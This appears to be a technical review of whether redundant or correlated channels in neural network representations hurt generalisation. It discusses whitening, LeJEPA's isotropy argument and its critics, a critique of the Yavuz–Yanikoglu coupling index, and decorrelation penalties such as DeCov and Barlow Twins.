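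Isotropic channels don't meet these conditions. Their stable rank equals the number of channels, and an exact fit to noisy labels generally requires at least as many channels as examples. In the example with 1,000 equal directions, the noise spreads thinly and adds only 0.11 times its variance to the error, but the signal is spread thinly too. The uneven spectrum adds 0.20 times the noise variance, which is a small drawback if it recovers 99% of the target. These results are for one kind of fit. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when the weights are kept small by another measure, such as the sum of their absolute values, the outcome can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

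### When whitening harms generalisation

Wadia and colleagues prove a more drastic result about whitening the inputs before training. It applies to any network with a fully connected first layer whose initial random weights favour no direction. Gradient descent on such a network can use the training inputs only through their inner products with one another, which measure how similar the inputs are. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, whitening the training and test inputs together makes every inner product between different inputs zero. All inputs are then equally dissimilar, so the network can do no better than chance on the test inputs.

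After whitening with statistics from the training set alone, a network can still generalise to some extent because it can interpolate between training examples. The expected harm from whitening also shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the number of dimensions, and is minimal when examples far outnumber dimensions.

A linear model trained from zero by gradient descent in continuous time has learned a share 1 − exp(−λ_i t) of the signal along axis i after time t. At t = 1, this share is 0.80 and 0.33 for the correlated pair, and 0.63 along both axes after whitening. Stopping early therefore works much like a ridge penalty. If the high-variance axes carry signal and the others mostly carry noise, whitening makes the model fit the noise as quickly as the signal.

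On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks trained on whitened images still had a 20% gap in performance at the largest dataset size, where examples outnumbered dimensions by about ten to one. Wadia and colleagues also trained linear probes on the 512 outputs of an untrained convolutional network. Whitening made the probes converge faster but always lowered their best test accuracy. Milder forms of whitening can help, however. Second-order optimisation, which is equivalent to whitening in linear models, gave a lower test loss than ordinary gradient descent when moderately regularised.

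These experiments whitened pixels and random features, whose contents were fixed before whitening. An encoder trained to produce isotropic channels is a different case, because training can change what the channels contain and may leave out the noise.

### LeJEPA: a theorem in favour of independent channels

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that the best distribution of channel values when the downstream task is unknown is the isotropic Gaussian, under which all channels are independent and have equal variance. They work with joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the representation of one view of an image from that of another, such as a different crop. An encoder could make this prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same point, so these methods need a way to prevent this collapse.

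For linear probes with a ridge penalty and a fixed total variance, Balestriero and LeCun show that any uneven spectrum gives more bias than an even one on at least one task. Their proof places the target's weights along the axis with the smallest eigenvalue. In the earlier example, the penalty shrinks weights on that axis by 50%, compared with 29% when the eigenvalues are equal. It would shrink weights on the largest axis by only 20%, so the result is about the least favourable task.

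They show that, without a penalty, an uneven spectrum makes the fitted weights vary more between training sets. The total variance of the weights is proportional to Σ 1/λ_i, which is 3.125 for the correlated pair and 2 for the whitened pair. The predictions are no less accurate, though, because the less certain weights along low-variance axes multiply smaller values, and the two effects cancel exactly.

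The main theorem covers nonlinear probes. One of these predicts the label of a new point by averaging the labels of all training points within a fixed radius. If the points are denser on one side, the average leans that way, and the resulting error grows with the slope of the target. Averaged over tasks and inputs, the part of the squared bias that depends on density is proportional to the Fisher information:

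J(p) = average of ‖∇ log p(z)‖²

Here p is the density of the representations. Among distributions with a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian is the only one that minimises J. For a Gaussian whose covariance has eigenvalues λ_i, J is again Σ 1/λ_i. Balestriero and LeCun obtain a similar result for kernel probes, which give nearby points more weight, but in that case they minimise an upper bound on the bias.

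The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The total variance is fixed, since otherwise spreading the points out would always lower J.
- The density is smooth and the radius is small.
- New inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which excludes transfer to a different kind of data.
- Tasks have no preferred direction. On average, the target changes equally steeply along every direction of the representation, at every point.

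The result depends mostly on the last assumption, which also fixes how steep tasks are per unit of distance in the representation, whichever encoder produced it. But doubling a channel's width makes the same task half as steep along it. The theorem therefore compares encoders on equally steep families of tasks, and doesn't show what whitening would do to one given task. *Var-JEPA* (2026), which replaces part of the fixed Gaussian target with a learned distribution, describes the claim as minimax optimality for a broad class of probes. The proof is narrower, because it bounds bias rather than total error.

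To push representations towards the Gaussian, Balestriero and LeCun add a penalty called Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg):

1. Draw random directions (they recommend 1,024) and project each representation in the batch onto every direction, which gives a list of single numbers u per direction.
2. For a range of values of t, average exp(itu) over the batch and compare the result with exp(−t²/2), its value for a standard Gaussian.
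3. Add up the squared differences with weights that favour small t, then average over directions. Draw new directions at the next training step.

A distribution is an isotropic Gaussian with variance 1 exactly when all its projections are standard Gaussians. With enough directions and data, SIGReg can therefore detect the X-shaped cloud that VICReg's variance and covariance terms miss. The full loss is (1 − λ) times the prediction error plus λ times SIGReg, with a recommended λ of 0.05.

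A linear probe on one of the large encoders they trained this way on ImageNet reached 79% accuracy. Across runs, lower training loss went with higher downstream accuracy. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the two orderings, was about 0.85 in magnitude, and dividing the loss by λ^0.4 raised it to nearly 0.99. They found the exponent by comparing losses with accuracies, so 0.85 is the fairer guide for someone who has no labels. The loss also includes the prediction error, so we can't tell from the correlation how much isotropy contributed.

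### A reply: the features are not isotropic

Das and Chaudhari (2026) dispute both LeJEPA's method and its goal in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They confined batches of 256 representations to random subspaces of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted every batch that filled only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that filled only 32.

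Using more random directions doesn't fix this. When representations fill 48 of 64 dimensions, the variance of their projections typically differs from 1 by about 0.10. In a batch of 256, sampling error alone produces differences of about 0.09. A batch of 1,024 lowers the sampling error to about 0.04, and Das and Chaudhari found that SIGReg then rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

Trained encoders had the same weakness. Das and Chaudhari measured the participation ratio, (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i², which is 64 if 64 directions have equal variance. For an encoder trained with SIGReg, the ratio was 22.6 after 40 passes through the data and only about 40 after 200 passes.

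The objection to the goal comes from the prediction term. If all views of an image have representations of the same length, the image's contribution to that term is proportional to the squared length times the disagreement between the directions of its views. The prediction term is therefore lower when ambiguous images, whose views disagree more, have shorter representations. The other part of the LeJEPA loss favours an isotropic Gaussian, in which length and direction are independent, so the two parts conflict.

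Das and Chaudhari tested this on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with penalties that control length and direction separately:

| Penalty | Linear-probe accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and their independence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

Enforcing the Gaussian target more faithfully raised accuracy by about a point, which supports LeJEPA, but dropping the independence requirement added another point, which is evidence against the full Gaussian target.

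The results don't show that correlated channels are better, although the paper's title could suggest it. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the lengths and directions have their target distributions, every eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix (the covariance matrix when means are zero) lies within 2/√d of 1, even if length depends on direction. With 256 channels, that is between 0.875 and 1.125. In their 64-channel experiment, the participation ratio was 49 to 53 without the independence requirement, compared with about 40 under SIGReg. So the more accurate method spread variance more evenly, while allowing a nonlinear dependence that correlations can't detect.

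Their final version, PolarReg, also did better than LeJEPA on ImageNet itself, scoring 77.2% against 75.6% after 100 passes with encoders of the same size. But on a dataset of flower species, the same PolarReg encoder scored 86.2% and LeJEPA 91.2%.

Das and Chaudhari also point out that the argument for isotropy holds only for the worst-case task, whereas natural tasks have structure. Other variants of LeJEPA use different targets, including a uniform distribution on a sphere and distributions concentrated near a lower-dimensional subset of the space.

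### A different prior over tasks

Bai, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *MM-LeJEPA* how the best distribution changes when something is known about the tasks. They describe the tasks by a matrix W, the average of ∇η ∇ηᵀ, where η is the target function. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly tasks depend on each channel, and its off-diagonal entries show which channels tasks tend to use together. The quantity to minimise becomes a W-weighted Fisher information. They also assume something about the curvature of tasks to isolate the part of the bias that depends on the distribution, whereas LeJEPA's formula left a remainder of the same order as its main term.

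If W treats all directions alike, the isotropic Gaussian is still optimal. Bai and colleagues consider sound and video recorded together, where some content, such as a barking dog, appears in both. A task about the dog can use matching audio and video channels in the same way. If ω is the resulting correlation between the task's slopes along two matching channels, the best correlation between the channels themselves is

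ρ = ω / (1 + √(1 − ω²))

For ω = 15/17, about 0.88, this gives ρ = 0.6. The correlated pair used throughout this section is therefore the optimal representation for that family of tasks, and whitening it would make it worse by LeJEPA's criterion. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) gives another exception, where the data have a known symmetry and the target needs to be isotropic only within blocks of channels.

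Nobody knows ω before training, so Bai and colleagues tried several values of ρ. With a probe on frozen features, accuracy on VGGSound, a set of video clips in 309 classes, was 42.9% at ρ = 0, 49.7% at 0.4, 50.3% at 0.8 and 48.7% at 0.99. The peak between the extremes fits the theory, but most of the gain may come from using each modality to help train the other. The prediction loss works within each modality, so the joint target is the only part of training that links sound to video. Removing that target gave 43.4%, almost the same as requiring zero correlation. Accuracy was also measured on the encoders' features, while the Gaussian target applied to the output of a projector.

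Another of their ablations is directly relevant to the capacity argument. When they removed the prediction loss but kept SIGReg, which still pushed the channels within each modality towards independence, accuracy on VGGSound fell from 50.3% to 12.4%.

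## Does the coupling-matrix index predict accuracy and reconstruction error?

If overlapping channels waste capacity, networks with more overlap should classify less accurately and rebuild their inputs less well. Yavuz and Yanikoglu looked for this pattern in September 2025 by training well over a thousand small networks and scoring each with their coupling index. They conclude that a low index reliably predicts high accuracy or low reconstruction error. Their plots may well show such an association. However, the score they appear to have computed depends on the shape of a distribution of weights, and says almost nothing about how strongly the channels are related. Differences in how the networks were trained could also produce the same pattern. (Worked numbers in this section are calculations made for this report unless a source is named.)

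### Where the coupling matrix sits

The index comes from a d × d matrix C of learnable weights in the network. In a network with one hidden layer, the input x becomes d hidden channels, h = g(Wx + b), where g is a nonlinear function applied to each channel. The matrix then mixes these channels linearly to give h̃ = Ch. Entry C_ij is the weight of old channel j in new channel i, so an off-diagonal entry links two different channels.

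Yavuz and Yanikoglu describe two placements for the coupling layer. An in-between layer sits on the path to the output, so the prediction is ŷ = VCh, where V holds the output weights. An auxiliary layer sits on a side branch, so the prediction is ŷ = Vh, and h̃ goes to a second training objective, which they don't define. They also don't say which placement each experiment used.

They argue that, in the ideal case, C reduces to the identity matrix and its off-diagonal entries look like Gaussian noise. They call this case disentangled, meaning only that the channels are uncorrelated. Their experiments involve no known generative factors.

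### Two versions of the index

The version with a theoretical justification starts from correlations. Let r_ij be the correlation between channels i and j in a sample of n inputs. The Fisher transform converts it to

z_ij = √(n − 3) × atanh(r_ij)

The inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh, barely changes small correlations but stretches those near −1 or 1. If the true correlations between all the channels are zero, each z_ij approximately follows a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1.

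The index is the energy distance between the distribution of these values and the standard normal. *A One-Sample Test for Normality with Kernel Methods* (2015) gives the general formula, which for single numbers is

energy distance = 2E|Z − G| − E|Z − Z′| − E|G − G′|

Z and Z′ are two independent draws from the distribution being tested, and G and G′ are two from the standard normal. If the distributions are identical, all three average distances are equal and the terms cancel; otherwise the result is positive. Statisticians use energy distance to test whether data are normal, and *Tests for multivariate normality* (2020) notes that with enough data such a test detects any fixed departure from normality.

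The second version, which the paper sets out as Algorithm 1, uses the learned weights instead of correlations:

1. Take the d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries of C.
2. Subtract their median, then divide by 1.4826 times their median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median distance of the entries from their own median, and the factor makes it match the standard deviation when the entries are normal.
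3. For each standardised entry z, compute its expected distance from a standard normal draw, 2φ(z) + z(2Φ(z) − 1), where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. Average over the entries.
4. Average |z_i − z_j| over all pairs of entries.
5. Double the average from step 3, then subtract the average from step 4 and 2/√π, about 1.128.

Chance can make the result slightly negative, and Yavuz and Yanikoglu recommend reporting such values as zero.

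They present the weight-based calculation as an "engineering variant" and acknowledge that its distribution when there is no redundancy is unknown. They promise an appendix with its results, but that appendix compares ways of measuring non-normality on synthetic data. This leaves some doubt about which version produced the main results.

The scores are so small that they were probably computed with Algorithm 1. With 10,000 inputs, the Fisher version exceeds 0.01 once the standard deviation of the correlations reaches 0.007. The hidden channels of a trained digit classifier are very unlikely to be that close to uncorrelated, yet Yavuz and Yanikoglu report scores below 0.01 for nearly all their accurate networks. Their descriptions of the experiments also mention the learned coupling matrix and, in one simulation, standardisation by the median and MAD.

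### One hidden layer, seven datasets

The first experiment used seven datasets and networks with one hidden layer of 128 to 1,024 units. Four datasets were versions of MNIST, which contains handwritten digits: the plain images, rotated images, digits on random noise and digits on patches of photographs. Each MNIST version had 10,000 training and 50,000 test images. The other datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing.

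For each dataset, Yavuz and Yanikoglu trained networks with many combinations of settings. Learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, ranged from 0.000001 to 1. Initial weights came from either a uniform or a normal distribution, and the batch size, activation function and weight penalty also varied. They chose the combinations by random search and by the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which uses the results of earlier trials to favour settings similar to those that worked well. The text gives 96 trials per method for each dataset (1,344 networks in all), but the caption of the plots gives 128.

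On the MNIST versions and Fashion-MNIST, nearly all accurate networks had an index below 0.01, and networks with an index above 0.012 did poorly. A lower index also went with higher accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, most networks reached only 15% to 22% accuracy whatever their index. Yavuz and Yanikoglu attribute this to the limited capacity of one hidden layer. That explanation is reasonable, but a low index still did not indicate a better network on this dataset.

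The paper reports no correlation coefficients for any dataset, so it is hard to judge how strong the association is or how much it varies between datasets. It also takes the threshold from the same plots it uses as evidence for that threshold. A fairer test would fix the threshold on some datasets and then count how often it misclassifies networks on the others.

TPE found more networks with a low index than random search did, which Yavuz and Yanikoglu take as a sign that the index could guide the choice of architecture. But TPE searches for networks that perform well, so if accurate networks tend to have a low index for any reason, TPE will also find more networks with a low index. The result therefore reflects the same association between accuracy and a low index, and is not independent evidence that the index could guide the choice.

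### Three hidden layers and autoencoders

In a later experiment, Yavuz and Yanikoglu repeated the search with three hidden layers, again running 96 trials per method on the same datasets. They plot accuracy against the index, but in the text they mostly discuss a separate set of two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100. They give no figures for how well the index predicted accuracy in the three-layer networks, and say only in a general summary that scores up to about 0.01 went with good performance.

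Yavuz and Yanikoglu trained each autoencoder for up to 200 passes through the data and compared its mean index with its reconstruction loss on test images. The loss was low and stable at small index values but rose sharply above roughly 0.010 to 0.012. The rise was steepest for digits on noisy or photographic backgrounds and for the two CIFAR datasets. Yavuz and Yanikoglu describe the relationship as strong and monotonic, but again report no coefficient.

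Classifiers and autoencoders could share a threshold because redundancy causes trouble in both, or because of something else the two searches had in common. Both searches used the same ranges of learning rates and the same two distributions of initial weights.

### Why 96 channels?

Scores from small matrices are noisy because they have few off-diagonal entries. To find out how many channels the index needs, Yavuz and Yanikoglu generated matrices of Gaussian noise with 16 to 192 rows, some symmetric and some not, and scored them with the median and MAD standardisation. A perfect estimator would always give zero. With 16, 24 or 32 rows, the scores varied widely and tended to be negative. By 96 rows, they were close to zero with little spread, so Yavuz and Yanikoglu recommend at least 96 channels.

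They report that the spread falls roughly as 1/√m, where m = d(d − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of channels. In theory it should fall faster, as about 1/m, because the largest source of sampling error cancels when the entries are normal. Either way, chance is unlikely to explain the search results, because the noise should be well under 0.001 at 96 channels and every hidden layer in the searches had at least 128.

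However, the simulation contains no networks, data or redundancy. It shows that the algorithm reliably recognises normally distributed entries in a large matrix, but it doesn't address whether redundant channels produce non-normal entries.

### Wide layers on CIFAR-100

The authors' own study of layer width provides the clearest evidence against a fixed threshold. They trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-100, giving each layer 768, 1,536, 3,072, 4,608 or 6,144 units. They trained all 25 combinations for 500 passes through the data with AdamW, a common training algorithm.

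When the first layer was narrow, its index stayed close to zero. With 4,608 or more units, it climbed steadily and often levelled off between 1.0 and 1.2, about a hundred times the supposed threshold. The second layer's index rarely exceeded 0.25. But the best validation accuracy, 38.0%, came from the network with 4,608 units in both layers, whose first-layer index rose. The networks with 768 or 1,536 units in the first layer and 768 in the second reached only 34% to 35%.

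| Units in first and second layers | Best validation accuracy | First-layer index |
|---|---|---|
| 768 and 768; 1,536 and 768 | About 34–35% | Near zero for narrow first layers |
| 4,608 and 4,608 | 38.0% | Rises, typically to about 1.0–1.2 |
| 4,608 and 3,072; 6,144 and 3,072 | About 37.1–37.6% | Rises, typically to about 1.0–1.2 |

With 5,000 validation images, the standard error of an accuracy near 38% is about 0.7 percentage points, so differences as small as the one between 38.0% and 37.6% in this table could easily be due to chance. The gap of three or more points between the narrow networks and the best one is harder to attribute to chance.

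These results rule out the paper's conclusion that an index of about 0.01 or less is a prerequisite for good performance, at least as a general claim. They don't show that a high index helps, because wider layers may have improved accuracy for other reasons while also raising the index, and a lower index at the same width might have given even better accuracy.

Validation accuracy rose quickly over the first 75 or so passes and then levelled off, while the first-layer index in the wide networks kept rising. Much of the change in the index therefore had no visible effect on accuracy.

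Yavuz and Yanikoglu acknowledge the conflict. They write that redundancy "is not necessarily detrimental and need not always be minimized", and suggest that some of it could help a network discard noise and irrelevant variation. They recommend treating the index as a spectrum instead of a pass-or-fail test. Moving away from the threshold is sensible, but it makes the claim harder to test. Without a way to tell useful from harmful redundancy in advance, a high index is compatible with either good or bad accuracy. Yavuz and Yanikoglu also did not measure whether the wide network had discarded any noise.

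### Algorithm 1 ignores the size of the entries

Dividing by the MAD removes the scale of the off-diagonal entries. If two matrices have normally distributed entries, one with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other with 0.3, both score zero apart from sampling noise, even though the couplings in the second are 30 times stronger. *A One-Sample Test for Normality with Kernel Methods* explains that data must be centred and rescaled before an energy test of this kind. That is appropriate for testing whether the data have a normal shape, but a measure of redundancy must reflect how strong the relationships are.

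The table gives the score that Algorithm 1 would assign to large matrices with various kinds of off-diagonal entries.

| Distribution of the entries | Score |
|---|---|
| Normal, any mean and spread | 0 |
| Laplace (sharper peak and heavier tails than normal) | 0.011 |
| Uniform, any range | 0.013 |
| Normal, but 40% have 35 times the spread of the rest | 1.09 |

Laplace entries include more extreme values than normal entries, and uniform entries include none beyond a fixed limit, but the two distributions score almost the same. You therefore can't tell from a score of 0.012 how the entries depart from normality. In the paper's appendix, a Laplace distribution standardised by its variance instead of the MAD scores 0.0119, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, scores only 0.0076.

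The last row shows one way to reach the values seen in the wide CIFAR-100 networks. An index above 1 requires many entries that are far larger than the typical entry. AdamW shrinks weights towards zero at every step, so most entries of C could have faded while the rest stayed large. The paper doesn't report the distribution of the entries, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, the rise to 1.0 or more would reflect a growing contrast between large and small entries, and the couplings as a whole could even have weakened.

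Applying Algorithm 1 to actual correlations would not solve the problem, because subtracting the median also removes any correlation shared by all the channels. If the correlations were normally distributed around 0.5, the score would still be zero. Exact copies can also go undetected. Adding an exact copy of each of 48 independent channels makes half of the resulting 96 channels redundant, but the correlations between copies make up only about 1% of the off-diagonal entries. With 1,000 inputs, the average score would be about 0.008, below the claimed threshold. With 10,000 inputs, it would be about 0.02, because the other correlations would be closer to zero and the copies would stand out more.

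### The Fisher version depends on the sample size

The Fisher version does take account of how strong correlations are, but it combines their strength with the number of inputs. A correlation of 0.02 gives z = 0.2 with 100 inputs and z = 2 with 10,000. Suppose that the true correlations between channels are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The same representation then receives very different scores:

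| Number of inputs | Fisher version of the index |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 1.19 |

Yavuz and Yanikoglu call the index an intrinsic property of the representation and state that the estimate converges to it as the number of inputs and channels grows. In this example, the score has no finite limit, because it grows roughly in proportion to √n once the sample is large. Comparing networks would at least require using the same number of inputs for each, and a threshold found with one sample size wouldn't apply to another.

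The benchmark also penalises channels that are too close to uncorrelated. Whitening the channels on the same inputs used for scoring makes every sample correlation, and so every z, exactly zero. The energy distance between a constant zero and the standard normal is 0.47, more than 40 times the 0.010 at the lower end of the threshold. Perfectly decorrelated channels would therefore count as highly redundant, because the index compares the correlations with the noise expected from finite samples, and whitening removes that noise too.

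### Learned couplings are not correlations

The two versions would be closer if the entries of C behaved like correlations, but nothing in the network makes them do so. For the earlier pair of channels with variance 1 and correlation 0.6, an identity C has zero off-diagonal entries and leaves the correlation at 0.6. A matrix with 1.19 on the diagonal and −0.40 off the diagonal makes the new channels uncorrelated, so in this example the off-diagonal weights are larger in magnitude for the less redundant output.

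With the in-between placement, the network's predictions don't determine C. They depend only on the product VC so, as with the remixed channels in the previous section, C can be replaced by any other invertible matrix C′ if the output weights become VCC′⁻¹. The hidden channels h don't change either. The off-diagonal entries of C′ could be normally distributed, with a score near zero, or uniformly distributed, with a score of 0.013. Gradient descent will tend to reach some of these solutions more often than others, so the index may still correlate with accuracy. But any such correlation would reflect the training process, since the network computes the same function in every case.

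The auxiliary placement avoids this problem because V acts on h directly, but the meaning of C then depends on the second objective. For example, if the objective were to reproduce h, the identity matrix would do so perfectly no matter how strongly the channels were correlated. Yavuz and Yanikoglu describe the identity matrix as the ideal case, but Algorithm 1 can't score it because the off-diagonal entries have a MAD of zero.

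Bi and colleagues cite the index as a measure of correlations in the latent space. That is a fair description of the Fisher version but not of Algorithm 1. Their experiments use spectral redundancy, so they don't independently check either one.

### Could the threshold come from the initial weights?

Uniformly distributed entries have a score that is suspiciously close to the reported threshold. After standardisation, they are spread evenly between −1.349 and 1.349. Their average distance from a normal draw is 1.0204, and their average distance from each other is 0.8993. Algorithm 1 therefore gives

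2 × 1.0204 − 0.8993 − 1.1284 = 0.0131

The range of the initial weights does not affect the index, because standardisation removes it. The searches included uniform initial weights, so if C started from the same distribution as the other weights, a network that had barely trained could have an index of about 0.013 and poor accuracy without any unusual redundancy among its channels.

Some networks probably barely trained because their learning rates were too low. If random search drew the rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.000001 to 1, about a third were below 0.0001. Rates that low could leave C almost unchanged, depending on the optimiser and the length of training.

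Successful training would then lower the index. Suppose training adds independent, normally distributed changes to uniformly distributed initial weights. When the changes have half the standard deviation of the initial weights, the index falls from 0.013 to 0.004. When the standard deviations are equal, it falls below 0.001. Accurate networks would cluster below 0.01 because their weights had moved, and the same process would lower the index in both classifiers and autoencoders.

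Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025) provide some indirect support in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*. They trained 1,000 small digit classifiers from uniformly distributed initial weights and another 1,000 from normally distributed ones. They fitted a Gaussian model to the weight matrices and compared its predictions with statistics it had not been fitted to, such as the sum of the fourth powers of the weights. On average, the model's predictions improved during training for networks with uniform initial weights and got worse for those with normal ones. In the uniform case, the model predicted the sum of fourth powers worst at the start but soon predicted it well.

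The main matrices in that study were only 10 × 10, and Hirst and Ramgoolam pooled each one across many networks, whereas Algorithm 1 uses the distribution of entries in a single large matrix. Hirst and Ramgoolam's networks also trained successfully. The study therefore supports the idea that training makes uniform weights more Gaussian, but it is not direct evidence about the failed networks in Yavuz and Yanikoglu's searches.

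The choice between uniform and normal initial weights has little effect on how networks behave. Hirst and Ramgoolam's two groups reached average accuracies of 90.1% and 89.1%, even though the uniform weights also started with a third of the variance of the normal ones. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that when the means are zero and the variances match, the effect of replacing a normal distribution with another shrinks in proportion to 1/width in wide networks. An index that separates the two groups therefore detects a difference with few practical consequences.

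This explanation is a hypothesis. Uniform initial weights don't explain scores far above 0.013, such as those of the wide CIFAR-100 networks, or any differences in accuracy among networks that had all trained well. Very high learning rates might explain the high scores, since they can both ruin accuracy and leave a few very large weights.

Unlike Yavuz and Yanikoglu's account, the hypothesis predicts that networks that barely trained from normal initial weights will combine poor accuracy with an index near zero. If a learning rate below 0.0001 is too low to train these networks, about 16 of the 96 random-search trials per dataset should have produced this combination, and a similar number should have barely trained from uniform weights, with an index near 0.013. Yavuz and Yanikoglu link to public code and data, so other researchers could check this by marking each point in the plots with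 its initial distribution and learning rate. They could also rerun the searches with normal initial weights only. If the jump in error at an index of 0.010 to 0.012 disappeared, the threshold would have come from the initial weights. If it remained among networks with similar learning rates, the index would reflect something about successful training that initialisation doesn't explain.

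## What happens to generalisation when redundancy is reduced on purpose?

Yavuz and Yanikoglu compared networks whose coupling differed for reasons they did not control. Other researchers have changed redundancy deliberately, usually by adding a penalty to the training loss, and then checked accuracy on new data. Accuracy often improved, but it is seldom clear that removing redundancy was the reason, and some networks that generalise well are highly redundant. (Worked numbers in this section are calculations made for this report unless a source is named.)

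### DeCov and its successors

Cogswell and colleagues first trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with varying amounts of data, with and without dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen channels to zero at each training step. More data and dropout both narrowed the gap between training and validation accuracy, and both reduced the covariances between hidden channels. To test whether lower covariance itself improves generalisation, they then penalised the covariances directly.

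The first test of DeCov used pairs of handwritten digits side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always appeared with a right digit from 5 to 9. The test images did not have this pairing, so a network that relied partly on one digit to classify the other would make mistakes. DeCov raised test accuracy from 97.9% to 98.7% on the left digit and from 96.8% to 98.0% on the right digit, where the bias in the training data was stronger.

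On standard datasets the gains varied widely:

| Test or validation accuracy (%) | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.24 | 77.45 | 79.72 | 79.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.52 | 43.55 | 40.34 | 45.10 |
| ImageNet (Network in Network) | 58.67 | 58.95 | 58.85 | 59.08 |

The 0.18-point ImageNet gain from DeCov alone is about the size of the sampling error for 50,000 validation images. With AlexNet, another ImageNet classifier, dropout alone usually did best, and DeCov alone was a couple of points behind at higher image resolutions. Adding DeCov while fine-tuning networks already trained with dropout did not improve results.

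Cogswell and colleagues put more weight on overfitting, the gap between training and test accuracy, which DeCov always reduced. However, the gap can shrink because training accuracy falls. On CIFAR-10 it shrank by 15.7 points, 11.2 from lower training accuracy and 4.5 from higher test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, DeCov produced a smaller gap than dropout (37.6 points against 43.8) but also lower test accuracy.

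I doubt that decorrelation itself explains the CIFAR-10 result. The penalty applied to 64 channels with no nonlinearity between them and the output layer. Rotating these channels could therefore have made every covariance between them zero, and the output layer could have undone the rotation without larger weights. Training accuracy could then have stayed at 100%, but it fell to 89%.

One possible reason is that DeCov estimates covariances from small batches, where sampling error keeps the penalty above zero even for independent channels. The network can then lower the penalty only by shrinking those channels' activity. Cogswell and colleagues tested ordinary weight decay as an alternative explanation and found almost no benefit (75.29% at best). A penalty on the variance of the same 64 channels would have been a closer comparison.

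Later methods differed in what they made diverse. Rodríguez (2017), in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations*, decorrelated the weights instead of the activity, and left negatively correlated weights alone because including them interfered with decorrelation. This reduced overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, even in networks that already used dropout and batch normalisation. Rodríguez also notes that some earlier regularisers had been little used in large-scale image recognition because they brought small improvements and required extra computation.

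Laakom and colleagues (2023), in *WLD-Reg*, again targeted the units' activity rather than their weights. They argue that different weights don't guarantee different features, because a nonlinearity comes between the two, so they add a term that encourages units in the same layer to learn distinct patterns. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Redundancy of Hidden Layers in Deep Learning*, combined an unsupervised diversity measure with a second term that uses the labels. They report less overfitting and lower error on new data, but their combined measure can't be computed from the channels alone because it also needs the labels.

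### Removing the off-diagonal term from Barlow Twins

A redundancy term makes a much larger difference in self-supervised training, where no labels guide the encoder. Zbontar and colleagues trained Barlow Twins on ImageNet for 300 passes, removing each part of its loss in turn, then fitted a linear classifier to the encoder's 2,048 channels.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 71.4% |
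| Agreement between views only | 57.3% |
| Redundancy term only | 0.1% |

With the agreement term alone, the loss would be zero even if all 8,192 projector outputs were copies of one channel that responds identically to both views. The redundancy term prevents this, which probably explains most of the 14-point difference. That difference is evidence about extreme redundancy. Accuracy was not very sensitive to λ, the weight on the redundancy term, and this result is more relevant to moderate changes in redundancy.

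The last row is exactly what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. The redundancy term is zero when the outputs for the two views are unrelated, whether or not they contain any information about the image. Because the term compares different views, the result doesn't show that the channels within a single view were uncorrelated.

*Self-supervised Learning in Remote Sensing* (2022) describes VICReg as borrowing its decorrelation mechanism from Barlow Twins, but VICReg penalises covariances within each view rather than correlations between views. Zbontar and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which correlations within a view worked about as well as correlations between views.

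Other results from the same paper weaken the case that low redundancy causes good accuracy. After full training, Barlow Twins reached 73.2%, while BYOL, which has no redundancy term, reached 74.3% with the same kind of encoder. A method that whitens its outputs exactly, instead of just penalising correlation, reached 66.3%, though the training set-ups differed.

Accuracy also kept rising as Zbontar and colleagues widened the projector's output while keeping the encoder at 2,048 channels. When the projector has 8,192 outputs, they are all functions of the same 2,048 numbers, so they can't be independent, however small their correlations are.

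### Wide networks that copy themselves

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found the opposite association in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They wanted to know what the extra channels were doing in wide networks, which often generalise better than narrow ones even when both can fit the training data perfectly.

Researchers trained wide image classifiers, picked random groups of channels in the last hidden layer, set the rest to zero and measured test accuracy without retraining. Once a group was large enough, it performed about as well as a full network of the same width. Beyond that size, the excess error fell as one over the square root of the number of channels, so quadrupling the channels would halve it. This is the scaling expected if each extra channel added an independent noisy measurement of the same features.

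Doimo and colleagues call such a group a clone. It has three properties:

- It classifies the training set with almost no errors.
- A linear map from its channels reconstructs the full layer almost perfectly.
- The errors of that reconstruction are nearly uncorrelated, like independent noise.

A clone needed about 100 of the 512 channels in the CIFAR-10 layer and about 200 of the 1,024 in the CIFAR-100 layer, so each layer held roughly five clones. Individual channels need not resemble each other, since the copying happens between groups of channels. Linear redundancy, which measures how well the other channels predict each one, would still be close to 1.

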